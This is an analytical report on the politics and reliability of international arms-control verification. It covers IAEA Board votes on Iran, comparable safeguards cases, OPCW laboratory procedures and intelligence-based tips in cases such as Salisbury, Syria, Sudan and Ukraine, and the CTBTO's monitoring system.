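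| Feb. 2006 (report to the Council) | 27–3–5 | Cuba, Syria, Venezuela | Enrichment work restarting, and a document on shaping uranium metal into hemispheres |
| Nov. 2009 | 25–3–6 | Cuba, Malaysia, Venezuela | An enrichment plant near Qom that Iran had declared late |
| Nov. 2011 | 32–2–1 | Cuba, Ecuador | Credible information about work on a nuclear explosive |
| Sept. 2012 | 31–1–3 | Cuba | Twice as many centrifuges at the Qom plant, and clean-up at a military site |
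| June 2020 | 25–2–7 | Russia, China | Iran refusing access to two locations |
| June 2022 | 30–2–3 | Russia, China | No credible explanation for uranium traces at three sites |
| Nov. 2022 | 26–2–5 | Russia, China | No progress on the three sites |
| June 2024 | 20–2–12 | Russia, China | Two sites unexplained, and a growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent |
| Nov. 2024 | 19–3–12 | Russia, China, Burkina Faso | The same questions open, though Iran was preparing to cap that stock |
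| June 2025 (finding) | 19–3–11 | Russia, China, Burkina Faso | Undeclared nuclear material and activities at three sites, part of a structured program |
| Nov. 2025 | 19–3–12 | Russia, China, Niger | Highly enriched uranium unverified since the June attacks |
| June 2026 | 21–3–10 | Russia, China, Niger | The same material unverified for almost a year |
| Sept. 2026 (report to the Council) | 23–3–8 | Russia, China, Niger | No access to any nuclear facility during the quarter |

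On the second day of the Board's November 2026 meeting, the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling". The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* mentions no new resolution, so the September vote appears to be the latest.

Every resolution in the table would have passed even if all the abstaining governments had voted no. But if the Board required a two-thirds majority of all its members, as the OPCW's Executive Council does, the sponsors would have needed 24 votes. Both non-compliance findings would have failed, and the report of September 2026 would have fallen one vote short.

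### India, Russia and China

India's first two votes on Iran are the best evidence that governments trade votes for favors. In July 2005 the United States agreed in principle to supply India with civilian nuclear technology, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Congress had to change American law before the deal could go ahead. At a hearing that September, Representative Tom Lantos warned that India would face serious consequences for ignoring American concerns about Iran. Later that month India voted to find Iran in non-compliance, but told the Board in its explanation of vote that the finding was not justified. India said it had supported the resolution because the text kept the matter at the IAEA and left time for diplomacy.

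In January 2006, ten days before the next vote, the American ambassador in New Delhi, David Mulford, said publicly that the nuclear deal could fail in Congress if India did not vote with the United States. India voted to report Iran. The Hindu reported a year later that Stephen Rademaker, a former American arms-control official, had described the two votes as coerced.

The second vote, in February 2006, is the weaker example because Russia, China, Brazil and Egypt also voted yes, and India might have joined them without pressure. The first is hard to dismiss because a government that publicly rejects a finding but votes for it anyway is not following the evidence.

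But the deal does not explain India's later votes. It was complete by October 2008, and India still voted yes in 2009, 2011 and 2012. India then abstained in 2020, 2022 and 2025, although it had grown closer to the United States. American leverage seems to have worked best when India needed something specific from Congress.

Russia's and China's votes changed more. They abstained in 2005 and voted for every resolution on Iran from 2006 to 2012, even though Russia was building Iran's reactor at Bushehr and China was buying its oil. They used their support to soften the texts. In 2018 the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and Russia and China blamed Washington for what followed. They have opposed every resolution since 2020. After 2022 Russia was also using Iranian drones in Ukraine.

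Russia and China had at least arguable reasons for voting no in 2020. Iran was refusing access to two locations, but the suspected activity there was many years old, and the Board had agreed by consensus in 2015 to close its inquiry into past weapons work. Both countries kept voting no as the evidence got stronger. By June 2025 the secretariat had concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and had kept unknown material or heavily contaminated equipment at the Turquzabad site until 2018. Russia and China had both voted yes in 2011, after a report that relied more on documents and less on uranium traces, so their votes moved in the opposite direction from the evidence.

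Their public objections are not very specific either. A senior Russian diplomat called the September 2026 resolution "disgraceful", according to Press TV's *Russia slams IAEA board’s ‘disgraceful’ resolution against Iran* (2026). In a joint statement quoted by the Arms Control Association, Iran, Russia and China said that reporting Iran "lacks a legal basis". The Statute requires a report after a finding, so they would have to show that the finding was wrong.

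Burkina Faso and Niger, the two African governments that joined them, also fit the alliance explanation. Both have military rulers who broke with France and turned to Russia for security help. Niger abstained on Iran in 2020, three years before its coup, and voted no in 2025 and 2026.

PanARMENIAN.Net's *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025) lists how each member voted on the June 2025 finding against Iran. Of the 19 governments in favor, ten belonged to NATO and three more, Australia, Japan and South Korea, had defense treaties with the United States. No NATO member abstained. This pattern doesn't prove that alliances decided the votes, because an American ally could also believe the inspectors. Australia's ambassador, Ian Biggs, called the secretariat's findings "grave" the day before the vote, in *Agenda item 6(f): NPT Safeguards Agreement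 with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (Biggs, 2025).

The abstentions are harder to sort by alliance. The eleven governments that abstained in June 2025 included the rivals India and Pakistan, as well as Egypt, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia. Few of them are close to Iran. Some dislike a system that punishes Iran while Israel has nuclear weapons and stays outside the treaty. Others may have wanted to protect the American-Iranian talks due three days later. A government could abstain for either reason without doubting the inspectors or judging the evidence.

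Abstentions fell from twelve in 2005 to one in 2011, then rose back to twelve in 2024. They were lowest when the five permanent members of the Security Council voted together. A smaller country risks little by voting yes when the United States, Russia and China all want the same thing. When they disagree, it can abstain without offending anyone very much.

### Do majorities grow when the reports get worse?

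Votes on the Board sometimes follow the evidence. The largest majority came in November 2011, after the most detailed report on suspected weapons work, and 30 governments voted yes in June 2022 after the secretariat rejected Iran's explanations. But only 19 supported the finding of June 2025. Whether Russia and China support a resolution affects the vote more than the seriousness of the report does. Resolutions won an average of 29 yes votes when both countries supported them and 22 when both opposed them.

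The Board's membership changes every autumn, so these averages reflect both states changing their positions and different states voting. Comparing votes by the same Board is more informative.

In November 2024, 19 of the Board's 35 members voted for a resolution requesting a comprehensive report on Iran. The following June, the Board had the same members and a much more damaging report, and a finding against Iran also got 19 votes. One more member than before could not vote, which might hide a small shift. But a government that had doubted the case in November should have found the new report more convincing, and there is almost no sign that any did.

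On the next Board, by contrast, votes in favor rose from 19 in November 2025 to 21 in June 2026 and 23 in September. The requests also became more serious, from a demand for information to a report to the Security Council, which one would expect to reduce support. During the same months, Iran went from restricting inspections to stopping them entirely. This is the best evidence in the series that facts can persuade uncommitted governments.

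The June vote is not conclusive evidence, because a war began on February 28, 2026. The United States and Iran exchanged fire across the region, and the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear* (2026) reported that Tehran struck at several countries on the day of the vote. A neighbor under Iranian fire has reason to vote against Iran regardless of what inspectors find. The vote totals also do not show which governments changed sides.

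Baghaei correctly pointed out that about a third of the Board (11 of 34) had opposed the September resolution or withheld support. After the November 2025 vote, the Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) accused the sponsors of imposing that resolution through pressure and weight of numbers. But winning a vote is not a form of pressure, and the countries the ministry blames for "instrumentalizing" the agency could not form a majority by themselves.

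### Similar breaches, different treatment

Four other cases help to test whether the Board excuses friends of the United States for conduct it condemns in rivals. All four states had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states, so they had the same basic obligations as Iran.

| State | What it had hidden | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|
| Libya, March 2004 | Centrifuges and a nuclear weapon design bought on the black market | Found non-compliance by consensus and reported it to the Security Council for information only |
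| South Korea, November 2004 | Laser enrichment of about 0.2 grams of uranium, up to 77 percent, and separation of less than a gram of plutonium | Expressed "serious concern" through its chair, with no finding |
| Egypt, early 2005 | Experiments with small amounts of uranium and thorium, and undeclared material | Discussed the matter, with no resolution and no finding |
| Syria, June 2011 | A reactor that Israel bombed in 2007 | Found non-compliance by 17–6–11 and reported it to the Security Council |

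Defenders of the two lenient decisions said the facts justified them. South Korea had separated less than one eight-thousandth of the plutonium the agency counts as enough for a bomb. Its scientists had stopped the experiments, and the government disclosed them after accepting wider inspections under the Additional Protocol. Egypt also cooperated once inspectors asked, though it had not accepted the protocol. Iran, by contrast, had hidden an industrial program and repeatedly changed its story.

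The legal reasons for not finding South Korea in non-compliance are weaker. Neither the Statute nor the standard safeguards agreement defines non-compliance or sets a minimum quantity of nuclear material for it. South Korean scientists had enriched uranium almost to weapons grade without telling the IAEA, which is a breach on any ordinary reading. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's safeguards department until 2005, later argued that the Board should have found both South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance. It could then have closed the cases quickly, as it did with Libya.

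Both countries were close to Washington, which gives the steering view some support. That support is limited because the size of their breaches, their openness and their friendship with the United States would all predict the same outcome. Libya, however, had been an American enemy for decades and its breach was grave, yet the Board praised it for confessing and asked for no punishment. At that point the Board had not found Iran in non-compliance. Cooperation can apparently help a former enemy as much as friendship helps an ally, though Libya was also giving Washington what it wanted.

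The closest vote was on Syria. In May 2011 the secretariat reported that the bombed building was "very likely" a reactor. Russia, China and four other members still voted against the resolution, which passed 17 to 6. If the eleven abstaining members had also voted against it, the vote would have been tied and the resolution would have failed. The Security Council took no action after the vote. Opponents said that a building destroyed years earlier threatened nobody. They also resented Israel for bombing the site first and leaving the inspectors to examine what remained. The second complaint is fair, but it has no bearing on whether Syria should have declared a reactor.

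The secretariat turned out to be right. After Assad fell, the new government let inspectors dig at the site and told them about a hidden store of nuclear material (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). Inspectors found about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, mostly fuel rods, and confirmed that Syria had made fuel for the reactor (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). So half of the 34 governments that took part in the 2011 vote had declined to support an accurate finding.

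On September 9, 2026, the Board closed the Syrian case by consensus, the same day it reported Iran to the Security Council. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, Sonia Farrey, speaking for the four Western powers, presented Syria as proof that a state can choose "a different path" (Farrey, 2026). The secretariat had said that all its questions about Syria were resolved, which partly supports her claim, but Syria cooperated only after a revolution.

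### When a permanent member is the target

On March 3, 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine and seized the Chernobyl nuclear site, the Board deplored the invasion and called on Russia to stop its actions against Ukrainian nuclear facilities. The vote was 26 to 2, with five abstentions, and only China joined Russia in voting against. The resolution concerned safety and the control of nuclear sites, not diversion of material to weapons, so the Board had no non-compliance finding to make. It also had little evidence to weigh, because everybody knew that Russian troops held Chernobyl.

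India, Pakistan, Senegal, South Africa and Vietnam abstained on the resolution against Russia, but three months later Senegal, South Africa and Vietnam voted for the one against Iran. Those three criticized Iran over contested explanations for uranium traces but did not criticize Russia over an occupation that nobody denied. They could reasonably have thought that the invasion was outside the agency's mandate, but it is at least as likely that they abstained because Russia was more dangerous, or more useful, to them than Iran. The resolution against Russia did not make it leave Ukraine's nuclear plants, but its passage shows that a permanent member of the UN Security Council cannot block a Board resolution against itself.

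The Board has been more lenient with the United States than with Iran. When the United States and Israel bombed Iranian facilities under IAEA safeguards in June 2025, the Board met in special session but adopted no resolution. At the General Conference that September, Iran withdrew a draft resolution against such attacks. The Associated Press reported that American diplomats had raised the possibility of cutting the agency's funding if the resolution passed. Iran's complaint of a double standard is much stronger here than when it disputes the non-compliance finding. Even if the Board's criticism of Iran is accurate, its silence about the bombing looks like deference to the agency's largest contributor.

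### The June 2025 attacks and the loss of access

Iranian officials go further and say the Board helped prepare the attacks. Israel struck on June 13, 2025, the morning after the Board's finding, and Baghaei told Grossi that he had made the agency a partner in the war. Grossi replied that military action was a political decision unrelated to the agency's report. He added that inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon. This was accurate, since the report mostly concerned old activities and the agency's inability to verify that the program was peaceful.

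The timing does not show that the finding caused the attack. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, and a sixty-day deadline that President Trump had set for talks expired on June 12. The inquiry into the undeclared sites was already more than five years old when the Board requested its comprehensive report, though that request also came in November 2024, which could raise suspicion of a link.

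More plausibly, the finding made the attack easier to defend. Israeli officials cited it, and two of the governments most interested in its timing, Israel and the United States, which had sponsored the resolution, were soon bombing the country it condemned. None of this makes the report false, and the Board could hardly suppress an accurate finding because someone might misuse it. But the episode gives other governors a reason to hesitate next time, even if they trust the inspectors completely.

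Iran has also repeatedly responded to Board resolutions by limiting what inspectors can see or making its program harder to contain. After the November 2022 vote, it began enriching uranium to 60 percent at Fordow, a plant under a mountain, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*. Hours after the June 2025 finding, it announced a new enrichment site, DW reported. The four Western powers said in September 2026 that Iran had still not given the agency the site's exact location. After the November 2025 vote, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

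Iran chose these responses, and if the Board gave in to them, any state could silence the Board by threatening inspectors. But the responses also make abstentions harder to interpret. A governor who believes every word of a report might abstain because another resolution could leave the next report with less information.

The bombing did far more damage to inspections than the votes. Iran suspended cooperation and the inspectors left in July 2025. Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. It believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but has been unable to check, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Iran has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites occasionally, according to the Arms Control Association,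 but in the quarter before the November 2026 Board meeting they inspected only the Bushehr power plant. By then the secretariat was asking Iran for "incremental steps", Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported.

The report to the Security Council has not changed this. The Council met on October 27, but observers considered the referral largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, had dismissed the September resolution as a "political tool", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

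In November Iran told members that it had no solid guarantee that the United States, a Board member, would not learn what inspectors found and use it for further attacks. The four Western powers answered that no technical obstacle prevented inspections and that Iran's obligations still applied. They are right about the law, and Iran has used many weaker excuses. But the agency most needs to know where the enriched uranium is, and anyone planning to bomb it would need the same information.

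## Does evidence from national laboratories and intelligence services compromise a finding?

Iran was worried about information leaving the IAEA, but information also comes in from governments. They own most of the laboratories that analyze inspectors' samples and run nearly all the intelligence services that suggest where inspectors should look. A powerful member could use either channel to bias a finding without using its influence over the budget or votes. Inspectors have good defenses against a dishonest laboratory and some against false intelligence, but almost none against a government that withholds accurate intelligence.

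### What happens to a sample

To test whether a crater contains sarin, an OPCW inspector puts soil in a numbered container, closes it with a seal that shows any tampering, and starts a custody record that everyone who later handles the container signs. The inspected state may keep a portion of the sample so it can run its own analysis and contest the result.

A sealed container of soil goes to the OPCW's own laboratory near The Hague, where staff check the seal and divide the soil. They also prepare a blank, which is similar soil with nothing added, and a control, which contains a chemical they don't identify to the other laboratories. The Director-General then chooses at least two designated laboratories, the minimum under the convention. Each receives a coded set of samples and works separately. The UN team's samples from Ghouta went through this process in 2013, and the two laboratories'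 results agreed, as Üzümcü (2024) recalled in a speech.

If a government ordered its laboratory to report sarin in clean soil, the laboratory would find the added chemical in one vial and nothing in the other two. It would have to guess which of those two came from the crater, and a wrong guess would expose it because the blank can't contain sarin. In practice, a good chemist might recognize the real sample by its dirt, so the second laboratory matters more than the codes. The second laboratory would report clean soil, and the Secretariat would see that the results disagree. To fake a finding, both laboratories would have to report the same false result, and neither is supposed to know that the other is involved.

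None of this helps if someone tampered with the crater at Douma before the inspectors arrived, so Syria and Russia could allege staging without disputing every measurement.

### Who runs the laboratories

Any laboratory in a member state can apply for designation, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. It needs outside accreditation and good grades in proficiency tests, which give it 15 days to identify what is in a set of samples and report its results. Designated laboratories help run the tests. In one 2024 test, Spiez in Switzerland prepared the samples and a laboratory in Singapore evaluated the answers (OPCW 2024). To keep its designation, a laboratory must normally take a test every year and score three A's, or two A's and a B, in its last three tests.

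The most recent test ended in March 2026. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) then listed 29 laboratories in 24 countries, four of them under temporary suspension. These are presumably the four whose grades were too low to pass. Laboratories need a separate designation for blood and other biomedical samples.

| Location | Laboratories | Grades too low |
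|---|---|---|
| NATO members | 14 | 2 (Poland, Romania) |
| Australia, Japan, South Korea | 4 | 1 (Japan) |
| China, Iran, Russia | 5 | 0 |
| Brazil, India, Pakistan, Singapore, Switzerland | 6 | 1 (one of India's two) |

The Secretariat evidently does not grade laboratories by their countries' alliances, since the Chinese, Iranian and Russian laboratories all passed the proficiency test while those of three American allies failed. But the test only measures whether a laboratory can find a chemical, and a government that wanted to falsify a result would also want a skilled laboratory.

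The uneven distribution of laboratories matters more for trust than for accuracy. The Director-General chooses two of the 25 active laboratories. If the choice were random, both would come from the United States or its treaty allies in 35 percent of cases, and both from China, Iran or Russia in about 3 percent. The OPCW keeps the choice secret, so a skeptical government cannot check whether the two came from rival countries or from close allies. The OPCW could disclose which regions the two came from without naming them.

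No African laboratory is on the OPCW's March 2026 list of designated environmental laboratories, although one belonging to Algeria's gendarmerie had won designation, the first in Africa according to a 2024 OPCW newsletter on its Africa program. Designation requires expensive instruments and years of practice, and most designated laboratories belong to armed forces or defense research institutes. An accused African government would therefore have to accept results from laboratories on other continents, mostly run by other countries' militaries.

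The IAEA depends less on its members because it has its own large laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, though it also uses a network of about two dozen national and European laboratories. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, which pick up particles too small to see. The agency sends coded cloths to several laboratories without telling them which country the cloths came from, and it archives others for repeat analysis.

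These measurements can help an accused state. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, and Iran said they had come in on second-hand centrifuge parts. Pakistan, where the parts originated, let the agency examine similar components in 2005. Washington had treated the particles as a sign of a weapons program, and American government scientists took part in the review, but the results largely supported Iran's explanation.

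### Salisbury and the Swiss laboratory

The OPCW sent a team to collect its own samples of the Salisbury poison rather than rely on the analysis by Porton Down, Britain's designated laboratory. On April 12, 2018, it reported that its samples gave the same result and that the chemical was very pure.

Two days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read out what he called an extract from a confidential report by the Spiez laboratory. He said that the samples contained BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and its precursor. He also said that NATO armies had once stocked BZ and Russia never had, and he thought it fitted the victims' recovery better than a nerve agent did. If this were true, the OPCW would have left out the evidence that pointed to the West.

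The OPCW's laboratory had added the BZ precursor to the control sample, and "otherwise it has nothing to do with the samples" from Salisbury, the Director-General told the Executive Council on April 18, according to the OPCW. Both designated laboratories had found the precursor and reported it, as they were supposed to. The Swiss delegation neither confirmed nor denied that Spiez had taken part, but told the Council that its laboratory would not have written a report in the language Lavrov quoted, McLeish records. The extract Lavrov quoted also mentioned A-234, a Novichok agent, though he found its concentration suspicious.

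The safeguards therefore worked, but people who had not seen the confidential report had to trust the Secretariat's account of what was in the control. The Secretariat could have removed this doubt by giving several members a sealed note of the contents before the analysis began.

The laboratories could not determine who had used the poison. After two more people fell ill in nearby Amesbury and one of them died, the OPCW sent a second team in July and August. Laboratories found the same nerve agent, 97 to 98 percent pure, in a small bottle. This linked the two poisonings, but the case against two Russian intelligence officers rests on British police work, including thousands of hours of camera footage and more than 1,400 statements. No international body has checked that evidence as the OPCW checked the chemistry.

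In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. They had analyzed samples from his remains. All five countries have laboratories designated by the OPCW, so they are surely competent to identify a toxin. But the OPCW did not collect these samples, follow their custody or add a control. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Fernando Arias confirmed only that using such a toxin to kill would break the Chemical Weapons Convention. The accusation may well be correct, but it is the finding of five governments that were already hostile to Russia.

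### Why inspectors need spies, and what happened in Iraq

Laboratories can analyze only what inspectors bring them, and inspectors can't search a whole country. To find a site that a government is hiding, inspectors usually need help from other states' satellites, sensors and intelligence services, known as national technical means.

In June 1991 American intelligence helped IAEA inspectors in Iraq find trucks carrying undeclared equipment for enriching uranium. The Security Council had created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) that spring to eliminate Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs. UNSCOM used an American U-2 spy plane and borrowed many of its experts from governments. In 1995 it learned, partly through Israel, that Iraq had imported tons of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. When UNSCOM confronted Iraq with this, Iraq admitted producing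 biological warfare agents.

But the help also gave American intelligence access to Iraq. From 1996 UNSCOM secretly recorded Iraqi radio traffic to learn how security units moved documents out of the way of inspections, and it relied on American, British and Israeli services to interpret the recordings. In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American agents had also hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras and used it to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. UNSCOM's leaders said they had not known about this.

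The units that hid Iraq's weapons files also guarded Saddam Hussein, so anything inspectors learned about them was useful to a government that wanted to overthrow him. In December 1998, hours after UNSCOM's inspectors withdrew for the last time, the United States and Britain began bombing Iraq, and their targets included those units' barracks. Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, often as an excuse for keeping them out, and the accusation turned out to be partly true.

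This does not make UNSCOM's findings false. The growth medium was real, and Iraq did hide documents. But it damaged inspectors' access, because a government that expects inspections to help bombers find targets has a reason to refuse them even if it has nothing to hide. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM, put its inspectors on the UN payroll, and Hans Blix insisted that governments could give it intelligence but would get none back. That rule prevents open trading of intelligence, but an inspector could still secretly report to their own government.

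### Checking a tip on Iran

In 2005 the United States showed IAEA officials documents from a laptop that it said had come out of Iran. The documents described work on uranium conversion, high explosives and a missile warhead that appeared to suit a nuclear weapon. Iran called them forgeries and complained that it could not examine them properly. The complaint was fair, because the governments that had supplied much of the material did not let the agency give Iran copies.

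By November 2011 more than ten countries had supplied information. The agency checked whether the documents agreed on names, dates and organizations, and compared them with satellite images, purchasing records, interviews and facts Iran had conceded. It judged the material to be "overall, credible". A check like this catches a clumsy forgery such as the Niger letters. It would be less useful against a careful forger, who would also get the names and dates right. Some of the governments may also be passing on information from the same original source.

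Physical traces provided better evidence. In January 2018 Israeli agents stole part of Iran's archive on its past nuclear weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran, and Israel shared it with the agency. Israel is deeply hostile to Iran, but the agency did not have to trust it to inspect the sites identified from Israeli and other information. Inspectors took their own samples at Turquzabad in 2019 and at two more sites in 2020, and laboratories found man-made uranium particles at all three. Iran has suggested that saboteurs could have planted the uranium. This is possible in principle, but Iran kept inspectors away from two of the sites for months and never gave evidence of sabotage.

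A tip from a hostile state therefore need not compromise a finding if inspectors use it to decide where to look and base the finding on what they collect there. The agency's conclusions about Iran's explosives work are easier to doubt than its conclusions about the uranium because they still depend heavily on documents.

### Syria's reactor

In Syria, the governments with the intelligence acted on it before sharing it with the IAEA. Israel bombed the reactor in September 2007. The United States briefed the IAEA only in April 2008, when it released photographs that appeared to show the inside of the building. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the site. ElBaradei criticized the United States for the delay and Israel for attacking before inspectors could examine the site.

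Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008. They found particles of processed uranium, which Syria said came from Israeli missiles. The agency thought this unlikely, but Syria refused further access, and the secretariat did not reach its conclusion until 2011. If the agency had received the intelligence, which proved accurate, in the summer of 2007, it could have asked to see the building while it was still standing. Syria might have refused, but that would have been informative too, and governments on the Board would have had less reason to resent the way the case reached them.

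### Sudan, where the evidence has not arrived

In April 2025 the United States determined that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, during its war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. Washington imposed sanctions but published no evidence, according to the Arms Control Association's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*. Sudan denied the charge and complained that Washington had not gone through the OPCW. Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) checked where witnesses had filmed several videos and asked the United States to publish its evidence.

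At the Executive Council in March 2026, the United States' *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026) urged Sudan to declare its production facilities and munitions but contained no evidence that they existed. Arias told the same session that nobody had sent the Secretariat a "sufficiently substantiated request" and that it had no authority to act on its own initiative. In November the OPCW's head said that the Secretariat had still received no detailed information on the allegations.

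In September, security officials from an unnamed Middle Eastern country gave a dossier to The New York Times and The Washington Post, according to Semafor's *New dossier sheds light on Sudan chemical weapons allegations* (2026). allAfrica's *Leaked Intelligence Sheds New Light On Sudan Military's Alleged Chlorine Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that it contains more than 150 intelligence records, photographs, videos and intercepted messages. These include designs for a warhead holding about 33 pounds of chlorine and an estimate that 20 tanks of the gas could fill some 1,100 munitions. Those figures imply roughly 1,800 pounds per tank, close to the 2,000 pounds in a standard industrial container, so they are at least realistic.

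A forger could have made the same calculation, however. *Sudan Military Faces Scrutiny Over Chlorine Bombs* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that experts said someone independent would have to check the dossier on the ground. Several governments in the region have taken sides in the war, so it matters which one supplied the dossier and what that government left out. Newspapers can't demand to see a military base or send soil to two designated laboratories.

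The OPCW could do both if a member requested a challenge inspection, but Washington has not requested one. Governments may fear exposing their sources or sending inspectors to a site that turns out to be empty. Üzümcü recalled that no member was willing to request one in Syria either. American officials instead told the Council in March that they might have to revisit their approach to Sudan's seat there. *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (Matiashe, 2026) reports that Sudan will lose the seat in May 2027. Rwanda will lose its seat at the same time, so this may be ordinary rotation.

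Sudan has not seemed eager for an independent inquiry. A national committee it appointed reported in July that it had found no evidence of chemical weapons at the places it examined. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the American ambassador, Nicole Shampaine, called for unhindered access for the Secretariat. Sudan's foreign ministry replied that it had invited American experts to investigate and received no answer. Sudan could invite the OPCW and the United States could force an inspection, but neither is known to have done so.

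### Ukraine, where a government handed over its samples

Ukraine asked the OPCW for help and gave it samples to analyze. After the first visit, in 2024, the OPCW (2024) reported on three samples from a trench on the front line, including a grenade. Its team reviewed documents and digital files and interviewed witnesses to confirm that Ukraine had kept proper custody of the samples, and two designated laboratories then analyzed them separately. For the second visit, Ukraine provided nine samples from three incidents in October 2024, and the OPCW (2025) reported that all the grenades contained CS or related compounds. CS is a riot control agent, a tear gas that police may use but that the convention bans as a method of warfare. The OPCW found CS again after a third visit in 2025.

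The laboratories' work is easy to follow, including a mistake in how the OPCW reported it. In March 2025 the OPCW published a correction to its second report, which had mentioned only a breakdown product of CS in a soil sample where one laboratory had detected CS itself.

Collection is the weaker point, because Ukrainians, who are at war with the state they accuse, gathered these samples before the OPCW received them. On the third visit, the OPCW (2025) also compared Ukrainian methods of sampling and handling evidence with international standards. Such a review can expose careless work but would probably not detect a carefully staged scene. Finding CS in a grenade also does not show who threw it, and each side accuses the other of using chemicals.

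Russia asked for a visit of its own in July 2025 and had not received one by March 2026. So far, the dates do not support a suspicion of favoritism. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the Secretariat replied the same day, met Russian diplomats eleven days later and sent written questions on July 21. Russia took more than eight weeks to answer them.

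The OPCW has not formally blamed anyone for the CS, because its duty to identify perpetrators covers only Syria. Arias told the Council in March that members would have to extend that duty case by case. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use* reports that Dutch and German intelligence agencies said they have evidence of widespread Russian use. As with Salisbury, inspectors have checked the chemistry, but identifying who was responsible depends on national evidence.

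### Tips that governments keep to themselves

A verification body can check a laboratory's result by having another laboratory test the same sample, and it can keep part of the sample in case somebody disputes both results. It can often check a tip by visiting the site. It has no comparable way to discover a tip that a government withholds, because there is nothing to analyze and withholding it breaks no rule. The United States could withhold its pictures of the Syrian reactor for as long as it chose, and the IAEA had no way of knowing they existed.

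A few governments have a great deal of influence over which countries come under suspicion, even if every laboratory is honest. A state with good satellites has obvious reasons to report a rival and few to report an ally. Rival intelligence services partly make up for this, since Russia or China could tip off inspectors about an American ally. The IAEA also buys commercial satellite images, which let it look for new buildings without asking a government. But such images would not have revealed the growth medium in Iraq or the archive in Tehran, which inspectors learned about from governments that wanted Iraq and Iran caught.

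## Does sharing monitoring data keep the test-ban organization out of politics?

The negotiators of the test-ban treaty tried to avoid this dependence on tips from a few governments. The CTBTO's sensors send their recordings to one center in Vienna, which shares them with every signatory. The organization never rules on whether an event was a nuclear test, so members have no ruling to influence or block. This works well for large explosions, but it has worked less well for a faint signal from western China in June 2020, which the United States attributes to a secret nuclear test.

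### Why the treaty is not in force

Governments negotiated the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. *30 years later* (2026), from the physicians' group IPPNW, recounts that the talks ended on August 9, 1996, without unanimity. India was the main opponent. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, much as Britain later took attribution to the OPCW's Conference. The Assembly endorsed the text by 158 votes to 3, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

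That vote could not bring the treaty into force, because all 44 states named in an annex must ratify it first. These states had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from a German research institute, reports that 35 of them have ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, while China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, partly because senators doubted that anyone could verify it in Russia and China. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to put itself on an equal footing with the United States.

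The rule that all 44 states must ratify gives each of them a veto. If each had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 10 percent (0.95 to the 44th power). In reality the decisions are linked. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, recalls the old expectation that American ratification would lead the other holdouts to ratify one after another, and warns that an American test could now set off a chain of tests.

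### What provisional status allows

The CTBTO may build its network, run it and share the data. By February 2026 it had certified 307 of 337 planned facilities. Osugi lists three other tools in the treaty that have to wait for entry into force:

- Consultation and clarification, through which a member can seek an explanation from another.
- On-site inspection.
- Confidence-building measures, such as advance notice of explosions above 300 tonnes of TNT.

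The organization can practice inspections, and it planned an exercise in Namibia for 2026, but it cannot carry out a real one until the treaty enters into force. Even then, an inspection would need votes from 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members, so governments would still decide whether inspectors could go.

Signatories already have a legal duty not to test before the treaty enters into force, although much of the system for checking compliance does not yet exist. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) reports that the five permanent members of the Security Council said in September 2016 that a nuclear test would "defeat the object or purpose of the treaty", and that the Council recognized this in resolution 2310.

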